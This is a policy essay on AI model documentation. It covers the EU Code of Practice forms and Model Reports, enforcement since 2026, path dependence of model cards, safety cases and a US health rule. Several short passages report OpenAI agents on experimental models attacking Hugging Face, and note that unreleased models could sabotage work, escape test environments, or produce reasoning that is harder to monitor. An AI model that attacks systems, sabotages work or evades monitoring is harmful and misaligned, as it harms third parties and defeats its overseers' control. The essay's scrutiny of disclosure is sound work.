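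The duties began on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

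### The Model Documentation Form

The transparency chapter contains a form that signatories can fill in for each general-purpose model. They must record the same information even if they don't use the form. Each item has boxes showing who may see it.

| Part of the form | What the AI Office can request | What firms building on the model receive |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Developer, model name and versions, release dates, any earlier models it was adapted from, proof of authenticity | The same, without the proof of authenticity |
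| Model properties | Architecture, design choices, types and maximum sizes of input and output, number of parameters | Architecture, types and maximum sizes of input and output, a range for the number of parameters |
| Distribution and licences | Distribution channels, level of access, licence, any code or data released with the model | Distribution channels, type of licence, any code or data released with the model |
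| Use | Usage policy, intended or prohibited uses, kinds of product the model suits | The same, plus how to integrate the model and what hardware and software it needs |
| Training process | Main stages and methods, reasons for key choices | Nothing |
| Data | Types, sources, how the developer obtained it, amount, main characteristics, cleaning, checks for unsuitable material and bias | Types, sources, cleaning |
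| Computing power | Training time, number of operations, how the developer measured them | Nothing |
| Energy | Energy used in training, computation needed for a sample task | Nothing |

National authorities can obtain much of the information in the AI Office's column through the Office, sometimes in less precise form. For example, they see the amount of training computation only to the nearest power of ten.

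The public has no right to see the documentation. Signatories must publish contact details for requests, and the chapter encourages them to consider publishing the documentation itself. The AI Office must request information from the form, giving a legal basis and a purpose, and may ask only for items it strictly needs. Firms that build on the model are meant to receive the information intended for them without asking. Signatories must keep the documentation for ten years after release. Developers of free and open-source models are generally exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

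The form has no field for test results, which were central to the 2019 model card. Developers use it to report what they did about bias in their training data, but not whether the model works equally well for everyone. A bank building a loan assistant would learn the maximum input size but nothing about error rates. The bank could request more, because signatories must give firms that build on their models whatever information they need to understand the models' abilities and limits, normally within 14 days. But the bank would have to know what to request, and the developer could still protect its trade secrets.

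The form is most informative about subjects that developers have stopped discussing in public, such as the size of their models and training data. The AI Office can ask for these figures and for the number of training operations to two significant figures, which would usually be enough to determine whether a model is above a legal threshold.

### The Model Report

Test results appear in the second document, the Model Report, which covers only models with systemic risk. Measures 7.1 to 7.7 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* set out the report's contents.

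Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model, its training, its expected uses and the differences between versions. The developer also provides the system prompt and explains how it wants the model to behave, including which principles take priority and which topics the model should refuse.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and how much safety margin it has allowed. The developer must describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced that decision. It must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

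The justification depends on risk tiers that the developer defines in its safety framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. CSET thought that defining them in advance would stop companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. This may be too optimistic, since a signatory can update its framework as long as it records how and why.

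Under Measure 7.3, the developer should provide evidence, including all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines. It should compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. It should also describe how much time and access internal and external testers had, the limits of its safeguards, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

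The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents a company from choosing only the examples that suit it. But if one output in ten showed a serious problem, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time, and the AI Office would need 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The office can ask for more, and the developer must include any outputs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

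Measures 7.2 and 7.3 together cover the three gaps that Reed and colleagues discussed in the companies' public reports: sample questions, elicitation, and what would overturn the conclusion. The AI Office should therefore be able to follow a developer's argument from the threat to the decision to release the model.

Under Measure 7.4, the developer provides any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, who keep control over publishing their findings. The developer must also explain its choice of evaluator or, if no external evaluator tested the model, why the code allowed that.

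Measure 7.5 concerns changes that affect more than one model. A developer might report that a new training method makes models much cheaper to build, or that its models' written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. OpenAI publicly disclosed the second kind of change in its GPT-6 Astra card.

Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever something materially undermines the original justification. Examples include a serious incident, new tools, and an increase in the computing power a model uses to answer. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

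- The model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk.

The rule on updates would help with disputes like the one over Google's Deep Think. Google had signed the code, so if the February 2026 update materially changed what the model could do, Google had to give the AI Office a new assessment before release. It may have done so, but the Midas Project would have had no way to find out.

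Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office gets access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it immediately hands over an interim report containing its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in risk. Smaller companies may give less detail.

### What the public gets

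Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. Signatories can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

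CSET criticised this measure for greatly reducing public scrutiny. The main difficulty is the word "necessary", because the code doesn't explain when outsiders need to read a summary for a risk to be assessed or reduced. On a generous reading, they nearly always do, since independent researchers often find mistakes that a company has missed. A company could answer that the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk itself, which would mean that developers could publish less if they told the regulator more.

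The condition is also hard to justify. The measure already lets companies remove dangerous and commercially sensitive details, so the only extra information the condition lets them withhold is neither dangerous nor commercially sensitive. The condition also saves companies the work of preparing a public version, but a summary takes little work compared with the report itself. California already requires large developers to publish such summaries, so the EU's condition matters most for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

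The public may learn more from outside testers. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. The measure again exempts models that are similarly safe or safer. For other models, the public could get an outsider's account of using the model without its safeguards, which a company's own summary can't provide.

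### A regulator's reading and everyone else's

There are good reasons to send the fullest account to a regulator. The companies' main reasons for withholding test questions and elicitation methods don't apply to a confidential report. Unlike a journalist, the AI Office can ask for more samples, test the model itself and punish a company that refuses to cooperate. Companies might also be more candid about ambiguous evidence if their rivals won't see it, although the threat of a fine gives them a reason to be less candid.

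But the usefulness of a confidential report depends on the people who read it. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders, which argued that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The organisations behind the letter, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Outsiders cannot tell how carefully the AI Office examines a Model Report, or whether it overlooks the same things the company did.

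Public documents have revealed problems that a single official reader might have missed or kept quiet about, such as the doubts over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards and o3's virology score. Neither case required publishing dangerous details. It would be better if the regulator saw everything and the public saw all but dangerous information and genuine trade secrets. The code could achieve this by deleting the necessity condition from Measure 10.2.

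### How existing practice shaped the code

The code's drafters had many company documents to draw on. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft's safety and security measures with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including model cards and safety frameworks. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

CSET, however, thought the final chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, because a company may mention a subject in one sentence where the code asks for a full account, and five companies may have covered one measure while a different five covered the next. Stelling and colleagues were looking for precedents and did not judge whether any company complied.

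The code's wording also suggests that it drew on industry practice. Measure 7.1 uses the term "model specification", which is close to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Measure 3.5 mentions the "helpful-only" version of a model, which is developers' term for a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The code requires a framework with risk tiers, followed by a report on each model, which resembles what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already doing. The code's drafters made that practice more detailed and moved much of it out of public view.

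Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, was a vice-chair of the working group that wrote the code's transparency chapter. The index and the chapter cover many of the same topics, including computing power, energy and data sources. Both let a developer that rents its computers say that it lacks the energy figures.

That doesn't prove that the index shaped the form, because the form collects information that two annexes to the AI Act already required, which limited its drafters' freedom. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) dates the first proposal to November 2024, and Wan and colleagues designed their new indicators between January and March 2025, so either project could have influenced the other.

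The larger difference is who gets the answers. The index credits only what a company discloses publicly. IBM, the top scorer in 2025, signed the code, but so did Mistral, one of the three lowest, so a company can sign while telling the public very little. Companies' submissions to the index were due before the final code came out, so we can't tell from the scores whether signing changed anything.

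### Enforcement since August 2026

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive decisions about people, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The EU did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office's powers over their developers began on schedule. The office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from firms that build on models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

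The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies, but said the Commission wanted to know how they protect models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

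The subjects of the Commission's requests overlap heavily with those in the Model Report. The Commission may have wanted more detail than the reports contained, or answers from companies that hadn't signed the code. Virkkunen said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

The same week, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These included developers that had not published a summary of their training data, the one document about a model's contents that the AI Act requires them to make public. Euractiv had reported earlier that many had published only brief information or none. The legal duty to publish evidently had little effect in the year before anyone could enforce it.

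Safety incidents then took up much of the Commission's attention. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model at any point in the model's life, including before release.

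On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Uuk reported that it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a subject Measure 7.5 covers. The open letter that month urged the Commission to follow up its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

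Public system cards showed few changes after August that anyone could trace to the AI Office. Anthropic kept the same main parts in its September card and nearly the same page on training data through November. The four risk categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework match the four that the code requires every signatory to assess. But the risk tiers that the Midas Project complained were missing were absent both before and after enforcement began.

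Four months is a short time, and companies had already adapted some of their policies by the time the duties took effect in 2025. Readers also can't easily tell which public document is meant to satisfy Measure 10.2, because the code sets no format for the summary and a company can treat its system card as one. The measures on Model Reports don't require the AI Office to say which reports it has received.

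## Whether the early format has become hard to change

California lets a company put its transparency report in a system card, and the EU code lets a company use its card as the public summary of its Model Report. Both governments accepted a document that companies already published instead of designing a new one. Economists have a theory of how an early choice like this can outlast better alternatives.

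### The theory of path dependence

Path dependence is the tendency of an early choice to persist because it has become hard to change, whether or not it was the best choice. The economic historian Paul David popularised the idea in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), an article about the typewriter keyboard. Typists in the late nineteenth century learned QWERTY because most offices had it, and offices kept buying QWERTY machines because most typists could use them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936 that he said was much faster, but hardly anyone switched. David argued that this was because a typist's skill had to match the machine, QWERTY became cheaper to use as more people learned it, and typists could not easily undo their training.

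Another economist, Brian Arthur, worked out the mathematics in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Each buyer has a preference but also benefits from every earlier buyer who made the same choice. Suppose a new company values format A at 10 and format B at 13, and each company already using a format adds 1 to its value. If five companies use A and one uses B, A is worth 15 to the new company and B is worth 14. The new company chooses A, although it would have chosen B if nobody had used either.

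A newcomer that prefers B chooses A instead once A's lead in adopters exceeds (b − a)/r, where a and b are the values the newcomer places on the two formats themselves and r is the benefit from each earlier adopter. Once the lead is big enough to sway everyone who prefers B, all later adopters choose A. If r is zero, newcomers that prefer B choose it however large A's lead is.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a wartime US Navy study that Dvorak had probably been involved in. They also found that a 1956 government trial had shown no benefit from retraining typists, so QWERTY may have been good enough. They later argued that an early choice is a costly mistake only if people knew of a better alternative and would have gained more from switching than it cost them.

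The theory therefore sets three conditions for harmful lock-in: returns that grow with adoption, costs of switching, and a feasible better alternative.

### Do cards meet the conditions?

Having a card at all becomes more valuable as other companies publish theirs. Critics could embarrass Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released documents with their models. This suggests that r, the value each earlier adoption adds in Arthur's model, is well above zero.

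For a card's contents, r is much smaller. Readers benefit when every developer runs the same test in the same way, but developers often use their own tests or run shared ones under different conditions. A company that changes its biology tests therefore loses little comparability with its rivals but more with its own earlier models. Because some readers want to compare its new models with its old ones, the company has some reason to keep an outdated test, such as the virology test that hid o3's improvement over o1.

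Checklists may also make the format harder to change. For example, a company that moves material out of its card scores worse on STREAM. But checklists can change faster than cards. The Stanford transparency index replaced or adapted nearly all its indicators in 2025, so a company that had designed its disclosures around the old list would have had to redesign them.

SB 53 lets developers use a system card for their disclosures but doesn't require one. A developer could publish the same facts on a web page instead of a card. The law makes it convenient to keep the existing format without making it hard to switch to a new one.

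Reorganising a card also seems to take little effort. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each rearranged or shortened major parts of their cards within three months. Disclosing something new is riskier, since it may attract critics, help competitors or give a prosecutor evidence. Those risks explain why companies don't say more, but they don't come from the format researchers chose in 2019, since companies would face them even if nobody had ever published a model card.

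Some alternatives are clearly better for readers. IBM's FactSheets had stricter rules on test results and updates in 2018, and STREAM calls for details that developers could often add with little work. Developers may not see these alternatives as better, because they would bear the burden while readers got most of the benefit.

### One biology test in four documents

Suppose a developer gives its model 300 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. With safeguards off, the model answers 52% correctly, compared with 30% for human experts. The developer decides to release the model with strict biological safeguards. The table shows what a reader would learn from each document.

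| | 2019 template | Current system card | SB 53 minimum for a large developer | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the test | Evaluation Data and Quantitative Analyses | Section on biological risk | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, perhaps without naming the test | Evidence that the systemic risks are acceptable |
| The 52% score | Yes, with error bars and results by relevant factor | Yes, usually beside earlier models | Not required | Yes, with the scoring method |
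| The experts' 30% | No field for it | Often | Not required | Yes, if the developer used it |
| Elicitation | No field for it | Partial account | Not required | Described |
| Sample answers | No field for them | Rarely | Not required | At least five, chosen at random |
| Conclusion | Possible harms and steps to reduce them | Whether the model reached a threshold | Summary of the assessment's results | Why the risk is acceptable and what would undermine that argument |
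| Writer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Timing | With the trained model | Usually at release | By deployment | Usually by market launch, with later updates |
| Readers | Anyone who has the card | The public | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| Length of whole document | One or two pages | Often over 100 pages | Possibly under 100 words | No fixed length |

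The topics have changed most. A developer following the 2019 template would have broken the 52% down by factors such as language or type of virus, but the template had no place to explain how the score affected the decision to release the model. In a current system card, the score matters mainly because of that decision. Length has changed in both directions. Anthropic can fill 200 pages, while a single paragraph might satisfy SB 53. The audience has changed too. Mitchell and colleagues wrote for buyers, engineers and people whom a model might misjudge, but the fullest of these documents now goes to a regulator.

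In all four cases the developer writes the document, ties it to a release and summarises the evidence. The Model Report is much fuller than the others, but even there the AI Office might initially see only five of the 300 answers. Mitchell and colleagues had good reasons for all three features. Developers wrote the document because they knew how the model worked, it came with the release because harm began when someone else used the model, and it was short because readers were busy. The first and third reasons still apply, but the second is much weaker for a model that can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

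### What might replace the card

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest any developer has come to an alternative to the system card. Anthropic publishes them regularly, independent of model launches, and one report can cover several models and the platforms they run on. But Anthropic still records in each system card whether the model has crossed a threshold. A risk report doesn't need coding scores or a section on bias, so it replaces only part of the card.

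A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In the virology example, the main claim might be that a beginner could not use the product to make a dangerous virus. The supporting claims would be that the safeguards refuse such requests, that users can't easily get past them, and that the company would notice repeated attempts. A reader who doubts one of these can see which other claims depend on it. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described several kinds of argument for advanced AI, including that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even without those controls.

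A safety case could replace the parts of a card that deal with severe risks. The Model Report already requires much of one, because the developer must justify its decision and state when the justification would fail. But a company arguing for its own product can still convince itself that the product is safe. After a fire destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 and killed 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. A safety case is better structured than a card, which makes weak arguments easier to find, but someone independent still has to look for them.

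Online publication has changed the format in smaller ways. OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 card as a website as well as a PDF, and Anthropic has corrected cards after release. A dated change log lets readers see what a company has revised, which they can't do if it silently replaces a file. But the document is still a card, and the company still decides when to update it.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose going further with a "Hazard-Aware System Card." Software companies already give publicly known security flaws standard identifiers, called CVEs, so that customers can check whether their version has the fix. The proposal would add similar identifiers for AI safety hazards. Each card would become a running record of which hazards people had reported and which the developer had fixed, partly in a form that software could read.

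The proposal extends the card and keeps its name. A customer that learned of a way to make a chatbot give dangerous advice could look up the hazard and see whether its own version was still affected. That would be more useful to a hospital or bank than a test result from launch day. The comparison with software flaws is imperfect, because a programmer can often remove a flaw completely, while blocking one jailbreak may leave a reworded version working. The developer would also need to describe each hazard well enough for customers without giving attackers instructions.

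An outside auditor usually needs a company's own report to audit, although audits are sometimes presented as an alternative to such reports. In finance, a company writes its accounts and an independent firm says whether they are fair. An AI auditor could do the same with a card, as METR did with part of Anthropic's February risk report. This would affect readers' trust in the card more than the card itself. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, so SB 53 omitted them as a political choice rather than through an oversight inherited from the 2019 template.

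Outside testers provide a more independent alternative to model and system cards when they publish their own results for several developers' models, as SecureBio did when it compared how often models refuse dangerous biological requests.

Companies' cards seldom allow such a comparison, because each developer chooses its own tests. An outsider's results could replace the card for comparing models on one kind of behaviour. But an outside tester usually can't report what data a company trained on or why the company judged a model safe to release. The tester also chooses the questions, and developers could train their models to do well on them, so a buyer would want both.

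### Models that never leave the company

In 2019 a card had little purpose before a model's release, because an unreleased smile detector on a Google server could not misjudge anyone. Staff at a frontier developer may now give an unreleased model access to the company's code, research and computers. At that stage, the model could sabotage work or escape its test environment, or an outsider could steal it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental models, so no release had prompted a card.

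Cards sometimes include evidence from internal use, such as Anthropic's findings from logs of its staff's work with Mythos 5.1. But readers learned of these findings in September, when the model came out and the internal risk was no longer new. If Anthropic had decided not to sell the model, it would have had no launch to write a card for.

A card written for launch may also describe a different system from the one staff use. The finished product has filters and refusal training, while researchers may work with versions that have neither.

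The newer rules deal with internal use separately. Large developers send California confidential summaries of the risks, and signatories of the EU code must report serious incidents even if they happen before release. The public still can't learn from the cards which unreleased models a company is using or what they can do. OpenAI included a short section on internal deployment in its GPT-6 Astra card, but the section applied to a model the company was about to sell.

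Publishing these documents when a model is released is the best candidate for path dependence. The practice made sense for the models of 2019, companies kept it as their models changed, and California wrote it into the duty to publish. But companies might have tied safety documents to launches even if nobody had proposed the model card, because they announce products when they want customers and have little commercial reason to describe models they keep to themselves. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule instead, so there is no technical obstacle to separating disclosure from release.

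### A card requirement that regulators removed

American health regulators wrote a model card requirement into law and are about to remove it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) calls the programme voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to give users 31 facts about the tool.

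According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the 31 facts included who had built and paid for the tool, the patients it was meant for, its training data, its known risks, how well it worked and how the developer would monitor it. Most of these would fit under headings in the 2019 template, but the information about funding and monitoring went beyond it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

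In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the AI "model card" requirements (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). ONC noted that the original rule had cited two executive orders, on racial equity and AI, that had since been revoked (Federal Register, 2025). In a February letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) likened the cards to nutrition labels. HealthLeaders reported that he considered the requirement "one of the most significant guardrails" on medical AI at the federal level.

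ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described it as significantly scaled back. ONC had wanted to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It still removed the model card requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported that the rule also removes the duties to manage the tools' risks and keep the information up to date. The model card requirement is still in force in early December. Most of the new rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and Nonalgorithmic gives the same date for the end of the card requirement, which will have lasted just under two years.

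According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for anti-discrimination rules. The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers many changes, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

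Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that ONC was considering the wrong readers. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study information about training data, but a hospital's purchasing and safety teams can use it before they buy a tool. This objection is persuasive, and it also applies to frontier cards. Regulators will underestimate a card's value if they count only ordinary users. Few people who use ChatGPT will ever read a system card, but they may benefit if a researcher reads it and finds a mistake.

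Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts. A large hospital group may get them, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and may not know what to request. Some tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, so federal review won't necessarily make up for the missing card.

Nonalgorithmic contrasts the change with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. A record of actual decisions can add figures like these, which a developer could not have put in a card at launch.

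The health rule is good evidence that a legal requirement doesn't make a card permanent. It is weaker evidence about frontier cards, because OpenAI and Anthropic published them for years before any law required them and would probably continue if California repealed SB 53. The state legislature would also have to pass that repeal, while ONC could change its certification criteria by issuing a new rule. ONC also did not replace the card with a better format, and a theory about one standard displacing another explains little about a government's decision to require nothing.

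Sixteen experts from 13 institutions developed *AID-RT*, a model card for AI used in radiotherapy. They left out regulatory compliance because rules change over time and differ between countries, a choice that looks sensible given the events in Washington. They wanted a lasting template that would tell hospitals what they need to know about any such model, including one built in-house.

### The original form on a single-task model

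In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints with a database, but they need a classifier to find new ones. OpenAI published a model card with the classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) called this a first for the field in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell led the 2019 proposal for model cards.

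The card resembles the format in that proposal. OpenAI describes the classifier's architecture, intended use, training and test data, performance and limitations, and breaks the results down by estimated age, race and sex. It trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases with the help of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit.

The main detection signal found about 61.3% of the abuse images in which the person was tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Its false negative rate was therefore about two and a half to four times as high for the first group. An average over all the images could have hidden this gap, as it did with the commercial gender classifiers that Buolamwini and Gebru tested in 2018.

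Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test images resemble real ones. They also caution that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the labels are a rough guide to which images are difficult for the classifier. Even so, a platform can use the figures to set a different detection threshold or send more images to human reviewers, and OpenAI can look for the cause.

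Nobody can say whether competing classifiers are better than OpenAI's, because their makers publish no cards. Rodriguez and colleagues think fear of criticism or legal liability is one of the main reasons companies don't publish. OpenAI alone has taken that risk, and its figure of 61.3% would be much more useful if readers could compare it with figures from three rivals. This is an example of the increasing returns Arthur described, in which a format becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, so the first company to publish faces the most criticism at the point when its card is least useful for comparison.

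The classifier does one job, so OpenAI could test it on that job and say who it was likely to disadvantage. It can't do this as completely for GPT-6.2, which people use for tasks as different as writing poetry and hacking. The original format still works for the single-purpose models it was designed for, but it became less useful because frontier developers started building general-purpose ones.

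### Is the format fixed, or only the name?

One can argue that the format is fixed because its basic arrangement has changed little since 2019. The developer still picks the tests, writes up the results and publishes its own account at launch, even though cards now cover language models rather than smile detectors and have grown from two pages to more than 200. FactSheets proposed stricter rules at the start, but frontier developers did not adopt them. SB 53 accepted the companies' document, and the EU code's drafters wrote a more detailed version for a regulator. Most proposed reforms also begin with the card and add an audit, a change log or a checklist. Critics who complain that a card is late or thin also help establish cards as the normal way to disclose, because they are asking for a better card.

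One could argue that only the name is fixed, because the contents of cards vary widely. Group-by-group results were the core of the 2019 template but now take up little of a frontier model's card, and companies reorganise their cards within months. OpenAI published a card for its image classifier and a system card for GPT-6.2 in the same month, and they share little beyond the company and the word "card". Even that word isn't universal, since Microsoft writes Transparency Notes and the EU requires Model Reports.

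The second case better explains what the documents contain, while the first better explains who controls them. But developers have probably kept control because it suits them, and path dependence isn't needed to explain that. A company with no history of publishing cards would still prefer to choose its own tests and describe its own results. This matters for reform because companies stuck with a format none of them liked could switch together to an agreed standard, and would keep to it without much policing. If the present format suits them, they will keep to a stricter one only while a regulator, a customer or a court makes them.

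So far the evidence favours the second explanation. STREAM offered a shared standard for biology tests in 2025, and a year later reviewers still found Anthropic's published evidence on biological risk thin. Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office much fuller reports, but they have not started publishing that detail.

American health software will soon provide another test. Its developers have already built the screens that display the 31 facts, so keeping them would take little work beyond updates. If many developers remove the screens or stop updating them after 28 December, the legal duty was probably the only reason they maintained the cards. If they keep them, the reason will be harder to identify, because hospitals may have required it in their contracts.
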